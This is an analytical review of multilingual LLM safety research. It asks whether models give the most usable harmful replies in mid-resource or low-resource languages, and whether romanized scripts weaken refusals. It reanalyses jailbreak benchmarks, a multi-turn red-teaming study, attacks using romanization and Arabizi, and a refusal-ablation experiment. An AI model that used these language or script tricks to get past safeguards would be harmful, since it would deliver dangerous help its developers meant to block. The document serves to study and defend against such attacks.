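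## Do mid-resource languages yield the most harmful and coherent output?

Unsafe response rates depend on how harm is defined, and few definitions cover whether anyone could use the reply. To provide usable forbidden instructions, a model must understand the request, answer without refusing, and write coherently. As a language's resource level falls, models refuse less often, but they also understand less and write worse. The most usable harmful output might therefore come from mid-resource languages, where a model still writes well but refuses less than in English. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited, and the stronger models mostly do worst in low-resource languages.

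### Understanding, refusal and coherence

The argument fits in one line:

$$H = U \times (1 - R) \times C$$

$H$ is the share of harmful requests that get a usable harmful reply. $U$ is the share the model understands, $R$ is the share of understood requests it refuses, and $C$ is the share of the remaining replies that are coherent enough to use. The values in this table are invented.

| | High | Mid | Low |
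|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the request ($U$) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Refuses, if it understands ($R$) | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Coherent, if it understands and answers ($C$) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Usable harmful replies ($H$) | 5% | 20% | 14% |
| All replies that are not refusals | 7% | 33% | 82% |

The last row is $1 - UR$, which assumes that the model never refuses a request it doesn't understand. The low tier would appear by far the most dangerous in a study that counted every non-refusal, but the peak would be in the middle tier if the study counted only usable replies.

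$H$ rises from one tier to the next only if $1 - R$, the share of understood requests that the model answers, grows by a larger factor than $U \times C$ shrinks. This happens between the high and middle tiers, where $1 - R$ rises fivefold, from 5% to 25%, while $U \times C$ falls only from 0.96 to 0.81. From the middle tier to the low one, $H$ falls because $1 - R$ rises by a factor of 2.4 while $U \times C$ shrinks by a factor of 3.6.

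The peak moves if the model's skill changes. The next table keeps the same refusal rates and changes only $U$ and $C$. For simplicity, $U$ equals $C$ within each tier for both the weak and strong models.

| Model | $U$ and $C$ (high, mid, low) | High | Mid | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.90, 0.35, 0.10 | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| As above | see above | 5% | 20% | 14% |
| Strong | 0.99, 0.97, 0.80 | 5% | 24% | 38% |

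The weak model produces the most usable harmful output in high-resource languages, and the strong model does so in low-resource languages. In the original example, the low tier would overtake the middle tier if its $U$ and $C$ both exceeded about 0.58. The argument therefore implies a peak somewhere on the resource scale, not necessarily in mid-resource languages, and this peak moves toward lower-resource languages as models improve.

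The example's values for the low tier may already be too pessimistic for a good model. Shen and colleagues found that in 2023, between 65% and 82% of GPT-4's replies in low-resource languages were relevant to the request.

$C$ is also easy to get wrong because it covers only requests that the model understood and answered. Suppose all incoherent replies come from misunderstood requests. Then $C$ is 1 in every tier, and $H$ becomes 22.5% in the middle tier and 27% in the low tier, so the peak is no longer in the middle. Multiplying separate averages for comprehension and writing would count the same failures twice.

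### Small models in seven languages

Small models are a good place to look for the effect because their language skills weaken sooner as a language's resources decrease. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 open models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They asked each model 70 harmful questions in English, two high-resource languages (Chinese and Italian), two mid-resource languages (Arabic and Korean) and two low-resource languages (Bengali and Swahili). HarmBench's classifier judged the replies.

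The averages below are calculated from the rates that they published for each model.

| Languages the model supports | Models | English | High | Mid | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 35 | 52% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| English and Chinese | 7 | 24% | 28% | 16% | 9% |
| More than seven | 17 | 19% | 20% | 18% | 5% |

The English-only models follow the pattern of the weak model in the example. They gave harmful replies to half the questions in English and to very few in Bengali or Swahili. Wang and colleagues warn against reading the low rates as a sign of safety, because these models probably can't write coherent Swahili. They suggest the models do better in Chinese and Italian because some text in those languages got into their training data.

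Wang and colleagues' figures barely support their claim that multilingual models have a higher rate in mid-resource languages, which they attribute to safety training that fails to carry over. Of the 17 models, seven had a higher rate in the middle tier than in the high tier, eight had a lower rate and two had the same rate. In three of the seven, the difference was a single reply out of 140. They name Qwen2 and Gemma 3 as examples, but only Qwen2 fits. Its two models went from 11% in the high tier to 13% and 14% in the middle tier, while Gemma 3's two went from 23% to 22% and from 36% to 25%.

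Arabic and Korean also differ by more than the tiers do. The multilingual models averaged 21% in Korean, the highest rate of any language, and 15% in Arabic. The middle tier would have shown a slight peak if it had included only Korean, and a dip if it had included only Arabic.

The drop from the middle tier to the low one is much clearer, appearing in 16 of the 17 multilingual models. It fits the argument, but some of it may come from the classifier used to label harm. The classifier is built on Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text, so it may miss harmful replies in Bengali and Swahili. It also labels harm regardless of whether the reply is usable. The study measures fluency separately, but those measures include a reading-ease formula designed for English, so we can't use them to judge how coherent a Bengali reply is.

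Refusal rates may change as skill improves, though the example holds them fixed. In the same study, models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, gave fewer harmful replies to direct requests in English (a correlation of −0.71). If better models also refuse more in low-resource languages, the low tier's rate will rise less than in the example, and the peak may stay in the middle tier for longer.

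### Base rates in Soteria

In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) tested a way of making models safer by adjusting a small part of their parameters. As a baseline, they measured the unsafe response rates of four ordinary open models in twelve languages. They used MultiJail, which they extended to the missing languages with Google Translate, and their own XThreatBench, which has 250 prompts per language. The high tier includes English, and the low tier consists of Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. These averages are calculated from their rates for each language.

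| Unsafe replies, unmodified models | High | Mid | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiJail | 41.6% | 43.5% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2 7B, MultiJail | 22.8% | 21.5% | 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B, MultiJail | 29.6% | 29.3% | 11.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MultiJail | 20.4% | 24.0% | 21.7% |
| **Average, MultiJail** | 28.6% | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XThreatBench | 21.4% | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2 7B, XThreatBench | 11.8% | 15.3% | 17.7% |
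| Mistral 7B, XThreatBench | 19.8% | 27.5% | 12.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, XThreatBench | 9.6% | 11.5% | 12.0% |
| **Average, XThreatBench** | 15.7% | 19.7% | 15.5% |

Banerjee and colleagues describe these results differently, writing that low-resource languages have the highest base rates on MultiJail, often above 60%. In their table, the highest low-resource base rate is 52%, for Llama in Tamil, and the low tier has the lowest average. Rates just above 60% do appear in the low tier in another of their tests, but that test combined Llama with jailbreak methods. The table contradicts the 60% figure, so the figure is not evidence of a steady rise towards low-resource languages.

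The average is highest in the middle tier on both prompt sets, by 1 point on MultiJail and 4 on XThreatBench. This is the best direct support for a mid-resource peak, but the pattern isn't consistent across models. The middle tier has the highest rate in four of the eight rows, the low tier in three and the high tier in one. Mistral's sharp drop in the low tier looks like a lack of skill, since its MultiJail rates were 10% in Tamil and 5% in Telugu. Qwen2 gave unsafe replies to 47% of the same prompts in Tamil and 14% in Bengali, so its low-tier average depends heavily on which languages are included.

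GPT-4o judged whether each reply was ethically acceptable, not whether it made sense or would help anyone. Even a large peak in these rates would therefore not have shown that usable output peaked.

One jailbreak test bears more directly on the argument, because the team edited Llama to disable its refusals and then measured the unsafe rate again. With $R$ at zero, $H$ is $U \times C$, so the rate should fall as resources shrink. On MultiJail it rose, from 49% in the high tier to 53% in the middle tier and 61% in the low tier. On XThreatBench it went from 30% to 39% and then 37%. The edit may have left more refusals in place in high-resource languages. If not, either Llama's skills held up better in Tamil and Telugu than the argument assumes, or the judge counted replies as unsafe even when nobody could have used them.

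### How useful are the replies when refusals are rare?

In *Speak Easy*, Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025) measured the quality of harmful replies as well as their frequency. GPT-4o refused the multi-step attack they studied in only 1.5% of cases, so differences in quality scores between languages mostly reflect how well the model understood and wrote each language. They tested English, Chinese, Ukrainian, Turkish, Thai and Zulu. After machine translation into English, two trained models scored the replies, one for *actionability* (clear steps that a person could follow) and the other for *informativeness* (relevant and specific detail).

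Actionability was highest in English and tended to fall with resource level. Informativeness was high in all six languages and highest in Ukrainian and Turkish, the two mid-resource ones. Chan and colleagues caution that the two scales aren't comparable, because the scoring models were trained on different data. So we can't weigh a small lead in informativeness against a loss in actionability to determine which language's responses were more harmful overall.

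The selection rates come closer to an overall comparison. For each step, the scoring models picked the best of six replies, one per language. If the languages were equally good, each would win about 17% of the time. English won 39.1%, Ukrainian 14.8%, Zulu 11.7% and Turkish 9.9%. So when refusal hardly matters, English gives the most useful replies by a wide margin. Mid-resource languages have no general advantage over low-resource ones, since Turkish won less often than Zulu.

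This supports the assumption that $U \times C$ falls as resources shrink, though it falls unevenly below English. It doesn't test for a mid-resource peak, which would also require refusals to differ between tiers as they do for plain requests.

Results from two other studies are consistent with this. Marx and Dunaiski's automated conversations worked best in English and worst in isiXhosa. When Deng and colleagues translated the AIM role-play prompt along with the request, ChatGPT's unsafe rate was lowest in the low-resource languages. An attack that overcomes refusal in every language seems to work best in the languages the model is most fluent in.

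Chan and colleagues also tested which qualities make a reply harmful. They took ten harmful replies in English and had GPT-4 rewrite each in 16 versions, with or without actionability, informativeness, coherence and conciseness. Twenty students rated how much harm each version could do. In a regression on those ratings, informativeness had a weight of 0.45, actionability 0.11, coherence 0.01 and conciseness 0.00.

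Coherence made almost no difference to the ratings, which suggests that $C$ should mean usable content, since a clumsy reply with the right details can do as much harm as a polished one. The result is weaker evidence for removing $C$ from the formula, because the "incoherent" versions were English replies to which GPT-4 had added bad grammar and vague terms, and a reader could still follow them. A model that replies incoherently in Guarani may produce nothing a reader can follow.

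### Studies in which the low tier is worst

Contrary to the hypothesis, several studies found that results for mid-resource languages fall between those for high- and low-resource languages. Some of these studies can't test the hypothesis because they counted only refusals. The 23-language study, for example, counted garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals.

*Minionese* seems at first to deal with this problem. Ifebi and colleagues passed every reply through a coherence filter, found that nearly all were coherent, and concluded that their success rates reflect real safety failures. The filter rejected a reply if any of four things was true:

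- a language detector found that it was in neither the requested language nor English
- the detector's confidence was below 0.3
- less than 80% of the text was valid Unicode, the standard encoding for characters
- the reply was shorter than 20 characters

None of these rules checks meaning, so a fluent English paragraph about the history of gates would pass as a reply to a Zulu request for painting instructions. A translation of the request would also pass, as would the same sentence repeated ten times. The filter would have passed most of the GPT-4 replies that human annotators marked as unclear in 2023.

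The filter may not have worked as described in the lowest tier either. Ifebi and colleagues used the language detector langdetect, whose standard version recognises 55 languages but not Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní or Javanese. The filter should therefore have rejected nearly every reply in those languages. A pass rate close to 100% would mean that the models mostly answered in English, or that the team applied the rules differently. The steep rise in their success rates is evidence about refusal, but very weak evidence about usable harm.

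Studies that counted harmful replies are a better test, although few of them judged whether the replies were usable. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had their highest unsafe rates in MultiJail's low-resource tier. The small Qwen and Llama models that Atil and colleagues tested also had their highest unsafe rates in low-resource languages, on both prompt sets. On TukaBench's translated prompts, nine recent models fulfilled requests more often in Yoruba (22%) than in Swahili (9%), although they often deflected in African languages. TukaBench has no mid-resource languages, but its results show that usable replies do not necessarily become rarer as a language's resource level falls.

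Llama 2 and Vicuna fit the hypothesis better, since both were least safe in MultiJail's medium-resource languages. Vicuna's unsafe rate peaks there only because so many of its replies in low-resource languages were invalid. The hypothesis predicts this pattern for a model whose refusals weaken early and whose language skills fail soon afterwards as the resource level falls. On XSafety, Vicuna was least safe in Bengali, but XSafety's judge had no category for invalid replies.

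The human labels from Yong and colleagues allow the closest check, because they separate unclear replies from those that bypassed the model's safeguards. The share of replies that are clear can serve as a rough proxy for understanding and coherence, and the share of clear replies that bypassed the safeguards as a rough proxy for $1 - R$. The figures in the table are calculated from their published rates and exclude English.

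| GPT-4, 2023 | Clear replies | Got through, of clear replies | Got through, of all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource languages | 98.6% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Mid-resource languages | 96.9% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Zulu and Scots Gaelic | 79.2% | 60.7% | 48.1% |
| Guarani and Hmong | 33.9% | 66.2% | 22.4% |

The last column peaks within the low-resource tier. GPT-4 was slightly more willing to answer in Guarani and Hmong than in Zulu and Scots Gaelic, but it misunderstood so many requests that it gave fewer than half as many harmful replies. In the mid-resource languages, it understood almost all the requests and refused most of them.

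The grouping needs some caution because it sorts the low-resource languages by how many replies were unclear, not by how much text they have. It therefore illustrates the mechanism without tying it to resource level. The standard for getting through was also generous.

A stricter standard could completely change the results. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* illustrates this by applying three automatic judges to a low-resource-language attack on three target models.

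| Success rate of the attack | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 92% | 100% | 96% |
| Trained classifier | 50% | 80% | 58% |
| Qwen3 as judge | 2% | 6% | 0% |

The Qwen3 judge rated almost none of these models' replies in low-resource languages as usable harm, while the trained classifier rated a great deal of them as harmful. If the Qwen3 judge is right, any peak must be in languages with more resources. Nobody labelled the replies by hand, so the table can't show which judge is wrong, and it has no separate rates for mid-resource languages. Neither judge is consistently stricter, since on another attack the classifier found no successes and the Qwen3 judge found a 37% success rate.

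Weak models probably produce less harmful output in the lowest-resource languages, because they can't understand or write those languages. A peak among mid-resource languages is much less certain, since it appears in some models, is usually small, and depends on which languages represent the tier. For GPT-4 and other strong models, the results are more consistent with a peak somewhere among the low-resource languages. The argument for a mid-resource peak also depends on refusal weakening steadily as resources shrink, which doesn't happen in the Grok models that Zhang and colleagues found least safe in English.

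### A measurement that would settle the question

A decisive study would measure understanding, refusal and usefulness separately, for the same requests in every language. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) offers a method that could be adapted. It starts from questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, and makes a model refuse them artificially. It then measures how often an attack gets past the refusal and, among those successes, how often the answer is correct. The "tax" is the share of the original model's accuracy that is lost:

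$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

If the original model solves 80% of the problems and the attacked model solves 60% of those it answers, the tax is 25%.

To apply this to resource levels without generating or reading anything dangerous, a team would give both models the same problems in every language. The original model's accuracy in a language would give $U \times C$, since a correct answer requires both comprehension and a usable reply. The refusal rate on the problems that the original model solved would give $R$. The share of all problems that the refusing model solved would give $H$, which the team could check against the product of the first two estimates.

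However, artificial refusals may spread across languages differently from refusals learned in real safety training. The team would therefore also need a set of real harmful requests, with native speakers correcting the translations and rating how useful each reply would be. The team could use harmless requests of similar wording and difficulty to measure how well the model understands and writes the language.

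The study would also need a large enough middle tier to detect a peak. It would need about 500 replies per tier to reliably distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 14%, even if every reply were independent. Replies in the same language aren't independent, and Korean and Arabic show how far two languages in one tier can differ. Ten languages with 100 requests each would therefore be more informative than two languages with 500 each.

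## Do writing system and romanization matter apart from resource level?

Many low-resource languages use scripts that are rare in training data. A model may do badly in such a language because it was trained on little text in that language, because it handles the script poorly, or both. Romanization, writing a language in Latin letters when it normally uses another script, changes the script but not the language. The results so far are contradictory, partly because studies count confused replies in opposite ways.

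### How tokenizers split text

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens, usually with a vocabulary built by byte-pair encoding or a similar method. Byte-pair encoding starts with a large sample of text split into bytes, the units in which computers store text. It repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new piece until the vocabulary reaches a set size, often 100,000 to 260,000 tokens. If most of the sample is English, common English words end up as single tokens, while words in languages that are rare in the sample stay split into several.

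Rare scripts make this worse. In UTF-8, the standard text encoding, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, while a letter of Ge'ez, the script of Amharic, takes three. If the tokenizer hasn't merged any of these bytes, a five-letter word takes 5 tokens in Latin letters and 15 in Ge'ez, although each Ge'ez letter stands for a whole syllable, which makes up for some of the difference. For a low-resource language written in Latin letters, the tokenizer can also reuse pieces it learned from English or French. Amharic shares its script with only a few languages, such as Tigrinya, which also have little text for the tokenizer to learn from.

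*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measured tokens per word in sentences professionally translated into 19 African languages. On GPT-5's tokenizer, the median language took 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English. Amharic took 7.4 times as many, and Bambara in N'Ko, a West African script, took 8.9 times as many. Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap. The average over the African languages was 3.31 times the English figure on GPT-4's tokenizer and 2.38 times on Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer.

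Somide treats these ratios as the extra tokens needed for the same meaning, which is not quite right. With $N$ tokens and $W$ words in a passage, the ratio for language $L$ is

$$P_L = \frac{N_L / W_L}{N_{\text{Eng}} / W_{\text{Eng}}} = \frac{N_L}{N_{\text{Eng}}} \times \frac{W_{\text{Eng}}}{W_L}$$

Only the first factor, $N_L / N_{\text{Eng}}$, compares tokens for the same meaning. Amharic often uses one word where English uses several, so the second factor is above 1 and inflates the result. If an Amharic version had 70 words for every 100 in English (an invented figure), a ratio of 7.4 would still mean about 5.2 times as many tokens for the whole passage.

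### Separating script from resource level

Tokenizers learn from text, so they tend to split words into more tokens in a language with little text, whatever its script. But some high-resource languages don't use Latin letters, and many low-resource languages do.

| Tier by web share | Latin script | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | German, French, Spanish | Chinese, Japanese, Russian |
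| Low-resource | Swahili, Yoruba, Javanese | Amharic, Burmese, Sinhala |

Models can respond unsafely even in languages written in Latin script. Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that GPT-4 was least safe in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, all of which use Latin letters.

A rare script does not always make a low-resource language less safe. In the 23-language study, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Swahili and Yoruba are the only low-tier languages that use Latin script. The published averages imply that Llama refused about 42% of harmful requests across Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala, more than in either Swahili or Yoruba. Qwen refused about 34% across the same three, more than in Swahili but less than in Yoruba. Amharic was the exception, with the lowest refusal rate for both models.

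Sharing a script with a larger language may make harmful replies less common. Shukla and colleagues got harmful replies about half as often in Marathi and Assamese as in Gujarati and Kannada. Marathi uses the same script as Hindi, and Assamese uses nearly the same script as Bengali, while few other languages use the Gujarati or Kannada scripts. Assamese probably has less training text than Gujarati, so the amount of text doesn't explain this order. Still, this evidence is weak because it covers only four languages and three small open models.

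### Amharic and Hausa

Amharic and Hausa make a closer comparison, because Akinode and colleagues consider their resource levels similar. They found that models deflected many more requests in Amharic than in Hausa but didn't fulfill more of them. They hypothesize, but didn't test, that the main reason is the Ge'ez script, which tokenizers split inefficiently, and that models may therefore understand the prompt less well.

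In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models exam questions in 16 African languages. For the ten models whose tokenizers the team could examine, accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word. This held in all 50 combinations of model and subject, but only 12 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In those 12, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word. Lundin and colleagues warn that scarce training text could explain both the lower accuracy and the higher token counts.

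The paper also only weakly supports a claim about script. Lundin and colleagues did not compare scripts, and they place Amharic in the middle of their range, below Swahili at 2.8 tokens per word. Somide's ratio implies at least seven tokens per Amharic word on GPT-5's tokenizer, since English needs at least about one. That is better evidence that tokenizers handle Ge'ez badly, but it doesn't show whether models misunderstand Amharic as a result.

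The TukaBench results themselves only partly fit the hypothesis. The table below is calculated from each model's published rates. It adds Yoruba, which uses Latin letters and which Akinode and colleagues place in their lowest resource group.

| Deflected replies | Amharic | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, translated (nine models) | 7.2% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Harmful prompts, adapted to African settings (nine models) | 22.1% | 17.9% | 21.8% |
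| Harmful prompts from Nigeria (nine models) | 37.5% | 17.1% | 24.4% |
| Harmless prompts, translated (eight models) | 31.0% | 24.3% | 38.3% |

On the translated harmful prompts, models deflected slightly less often in Amharic than in Hausa. Most of this gap comes from the prompts from Nigeria. An inefficient tokenizer should affect every Amharic prompt, so it can't fully explain the gap. Splitting words into many tokens may cause more problems in prompts with unfamiliar names and institutions. It is equally possible that translators damaged those prompts more when they moved them into an Ethiopian setting, or that the models have less information about Ethiopia.

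The gap is much wider in native speakers' labels, and the automated judge was especially unreliable in Amharic. Across five models and 50 prompts, native speakers labelled 63.2% of the Amharic replies as deflections and only 9.6% of the Hausa ones. But they also labelled 51.2% of the Igbo replies as deflections, and Igbo uses Latin letters. The models fulfilled 21.6% of the requests in Amharic and 47.6% in Hausa, but this doesn't suggest that they were safer in Amharic. Among relevant replies, meaning those not labelled as deflections, they complied at least as often in Amharic (59%) as in Hausa (53%).

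Mixing English into the prompts from Nigeria reduced deflections by about 17 points in Amharic and 5 in Hausa, averaged over GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok-4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The tokenizer hypothesis predicts this, because the mixed prompts contain less Ge'ez script. But they also contain less Amharic, so a weak grasp of the language would produce the same result.

### Five-turn conversations in seven languages

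Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, compared writing systems in longer exchanges, running automated five-turn conversations with six models in seven languages. A translation program translated in both directions. A conversation counted as a successful attack if the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found at least one unsafe reply.

The reported average success rate is 40.93% in English, 48.72% in the other Latin-script languages and 68.46% in the non-Latin-script languages. The last figure covers only Hindi and Japanese. Including Arabic, the study's third non-Latin-script language, lowers it to 65.3%.

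| Language | Script | Tier by web share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | High | 40.9% |
| Spanish | Latin | High | 44.7% |
| French | Latin | High | 48.5% |
| German | Latin | High | 53.0% |
| Arabic | Arabic | Mid | 59.0% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | Mid | 65.8% |
| Japanese | Japanese | High | 71.1% |

Resource level could explain some of the difference in Arabic and Hindi, which have less text than the European languages, but it can't explain why Japanese, which is high-resource by web share, has the highest rate. The study includes no low-resource languages, so it isn't evidence that risks are higher in them, although Singhania and colleagues draw that conclusion.

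These models may have had little training in Japanese, though. Four of the six belong to Meta's Llama family, which doesn't officially support Japanese or Arabic. In the Llama models, Japanese was on average about 27 points less safe than Spanish, French and German. In Mistral Large 2 and Command R+, the difference was about 14 points. Weak training in Japanese may therefore explain part of the result. But lack of official support isn't a complete explanation, since all four Llama models were less safe in Hindi, which they do support, than in Arabic.

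The choice of languages also makes it impossible to isolate the effect of script. Spanish, French and German are fairly close to English in ancestry and grammar, and the set has no Latin-script language that is very different from English, such as Vietnamese or Turkish.

Judging errors could widen the gap too, because one false alarm in five turns is enough to make a conversation a success. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies in German and 5% in Japanese, where translation into English may be worse. If the errors were independent, a model that never gave an unsafe reply would have success rates of

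$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 10\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

These error rates are invented, but they show how a difference of 3 points per reply can grow to 13 points per conversation.

Single requests in non-Latin scripts don't always get more unsafe replies than those in Latin script. In XSafety, ChatGPT was safer in Chinese and Arabic than in French and German. So non-Latin script is a poor general predictor of unsafe replies, even if it coincided with them in these conversations.

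### Romanized prompts in Minionese

Ifebi and colleagues kept each language fixed and changed the script of prompts they had already translated. They rewrote most languages in Latin letters, and Romance languages such as French in a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic. The table shows some of the cases where they report rates both before and after the change.

| Requests not refused | Plain translation | Altered script |
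|---|---|---|
| Llama, Hindi | 15% | 99% |
| Aya, Korean | 14% | 98% |
| Qwen, Yoruba | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen, Scottish Gaelic | 90% | 0% |

Llama's rate was also 99% in romanized Korean and 97% in romanized Chinese, but 0% in altered French. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that this weakness depends on a language's script rather than its resource level.

The rates near zero are hard to explain. Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic already use Latin letters, so romanizing them should change little beyond accents and special letters, and their rates should have stayed close to those for plain translation. If the change had made the prompts unreadable, Qwen would probably have given confused replies, which count as successes unless the judge mistakes them for refusals. It is possible but unlikely that Qwen really refused the requests, since it would have gone from failing to refuse 90% of the Gaelic ones to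 refusing all of them after a minor change in spelling. A processing error, such as failed conversions recorded as zeros, seems at least as likely.

The paper's figures support that suspicion. For Qwen, it reports the altered-script results as changes from an English baseline: −48 points for Russian, −44 for Scottish Gaelic and −38 for Yoruba. A fall of 48 points requires a baseline of at least 48%, which would put Gaelic at 4% or more and Yoruba at 10% or more, so neither can be at 0%. The Russian result also goes against the claimed pattern, because Russian uses a non-Latin script but its romanized prompts had a low success rate.

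The French prompts did change script, but French's tier had a low average unsafe response rate with plain translation (about 8% for Llama). A fall to zero may therefore mean only that the models still recognised most of the words and kept refusing.

The rates of 97% to 99% are more believable, but they show that the models almost stopped refusing, not that they gave harmful help, and they include any replies in which the model misread the prompt. Romanized Chinese is especially easy to misread because many characters share the same spelling, particularly without tone marks. Ifebi and colleagues attribute the failure to the models not understanding the prompt. If that is right, many of the replies were probably useless to anyone seeking harmful instructions.

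### The opposite result in South Asian languages

In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found that romanization lowered what they call jailbreak success. They tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and romanized the prompts with a program. Averaged over the models, the success rate fell from 75.5% in native script to 41.6% in Latin letters, and to 48.8% when the prompt alternated between the two. The rate fell in all 12 languages, with drops ranging from 23 percentage points in Tamil to 43 in Urdu.

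These percentages mostly measure how often a model marked its answer "comply" rather than "refuse" or "abstain", not how often it gave a harmful reply. The prompts combine harmless Wikipedia text with instructions typical of jailbreaks, such as orders to ignore earlier rules. A model that summarises a harmless article despite such an instruction hasn't done anything dangerous. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri do describe a single example of a harmful request, in Odia, which several models answered in native script and often refused in Latin letters.

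The scoring also treats confusion in the opposite way from *Minionese*. If a model answers in the wrong format, the program records the answer as "abstain", which counts against success. If romanization made a model both refuse less and misunderstand more, the two effects could therefore offset each other in the success rate.

| Replies to 100 requests | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
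| Refuses | 50 | 20 |
| Complies | 45 | 30 |
| Confused | 5 | 50 |
| Success if every non-refusal counts (*Minionese*) | 50% | 80% |
| Success if only compliance counts (*IndicJR*) | 45% | 30% |

*Minionese* and *IndicJR* use different counting rules, so the same change in behaviour would appear as a rise in one study and a fall in the other. This may explain some of the disagreement over Hindi, where the rate rose from 15% to 99% for Llama in *Minionese* and fell from 75.0% to 39.4% on average in *IndicJR*. The studies also used different models and very different prompts, so the counting rule may not be the only reason.

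Hindi and Urdu help show how much the native script matters, because their speakers can understand each other in everyday conversation but Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Arabic script. Success rates in native script were 75.0% for Hindi and 80.0% for Urdu, compared with 39.4% and 36.9% in Latin letters. Switching to Latin letters made far more difference than which of the two native scripts was used.

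The effect also depended on the model. Romanization lowered the success rate by 64 points for Gemma 2 and by 9 for GPT-4o, but by less than 2 for Qwen 1.5 and for Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages. Qwen and Sarvam were among the models that complied most often overall, and Sarvam followed the required answer format less than 20% of the time, so its small change is weak evidence of how well it understood either script.

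When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri let models answer freely, the success rate was close to 100% in every language. The models had no reason to refuse harmless tasks, so this part of the study can't show whether romanization affects safety. Their results suggest that romanization changes how models handle a prompt, but don't clearly show what this means for harmful requests.

### Arabic in Latin letters, and everyday writing

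*Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024) bears more directly on harm. It found that the models it tested were safe when prompted in Arabic script, but that Arabic written in Latin letters could get past their safeguards. This was true of both the formal transliteration that language learners and linguists use and Arabizi, an informal spelling popular in texting and on social media. The finding agrees in direction with *Minionese*, where Aya failed to refuse 84% of the requests in romanized Arabic.

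Romanization can therefore weaken safeguards, but the evidence doesn't show that it always does. An unfamiliar spelling can keep a model from recognizing that a request is harmful, but it can also keep the model from understanding the request well enough to answer it. Which effect is stronger could differ between languages, models and styles of romanization. The Arabic study reports that the models understood formal transliteration better than Arabizi, although people are more likely to use Arabizi.

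Pattnayak and Chowdhuri point out that South Asian users often romanize their languages and mix them with English. Many people who write this way are not trying to get around safeguards. But Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used standardised spellings, which they warn may not capture the irregular ones people type. Their rates, like those for romanized Korean and Chinese in *Minionese*, may therefore be a poor guide to what an ordinary user would experience.

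Serbian would allow a cleaner test, because its readers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters every day and a program can convert one to the other almost letter for letter. A team could send a model the same harmful and harmless requests in both scripts and count refusals, harmful replies and confused replies separately. Both versions would look normal to a reader, so any difference in the counts would be easier to attribute to the script.

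## Does a language's distance from English predict how well safety carries over?

The most direct test did not find that safety carries over better to languages closer to English, and most other studies can't separate distance from resource level. Some safety papers still treat the effect as established. Since most safety training is in English, refusals might carry over more easily to Danish than to Telugu, regardless of how much text each language has. Many low-resource languages differ from English in more than script. Swahili and Yoruba, for example, use Latin letters but have no known relation to English and are structured very differently.

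### How researchers measure distance

*Typological distance* measures how much two languages differ in structure. Many researchers take it from URIEL, a database that describes each language as a vector, a list of ones and zeros that record whether the language has certain features of grammar or sound. Separate vectors cover ancestry and geography. *URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) extended the database with five more sources, including one on pidgins and creoles.

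The usual distance is the angle between two vectors:

$$d(a,b) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}\right)$$

Here $a \cdot b$ is the number of features that both languages have, and $|a|$ is the square root of the number that language $a$ has. The factor $2/\pi$ makes the result run from 0 to 1. (This scaling is an inference from the published distances, which go as high as 0.90.)

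Suppose a database had only four features.

| | English | Spanish | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object follows the verb | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Adjective usually precedes the noun | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a definite article | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Noun endings mark case | 0 | 0 | 1 |

English and Spanish share two features, so the fraction is 2/(√3 × √2), or 0.82. The angle is 35 degrees and the distance is 0.39. English and Turkish share only one, which gives an angle of 66 degrees and a distance of 0.73.

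The formula ignores features that both languages lack, so the distance depends on how each feature is worded. If the second row were "adjective usually follows the noun", English and Turkish would both have a 0 there and share no features, so their distance would rise to 1 even though the languages themselves hadn't changed. URIEL+ reduces this problem by giving each value of some features its own column.

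Missing data is a bigger problem. After Khan and colleagues combined all their sources, 87% of the values were still missing, so users have to estimate them or do without some distances. The original URIEL used undocumented default values and put Croatian and Serbian, which are nearly the same language, 0.90 apart. URIEL+ puts them at 0. But when Khan and colleagues compared 20 URIEL+ distances between Indigenous languages of Central and South America with a measure from linguists, the rank correlation was only 0.19. *Modality Matching Matters* (2025) also objects to using the same angle-based measure for geography, ancestry and structure, because the three kinds of data are built so differently.

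URIEL+ contains no information on writing systems, so its distances leave out any effect of script.

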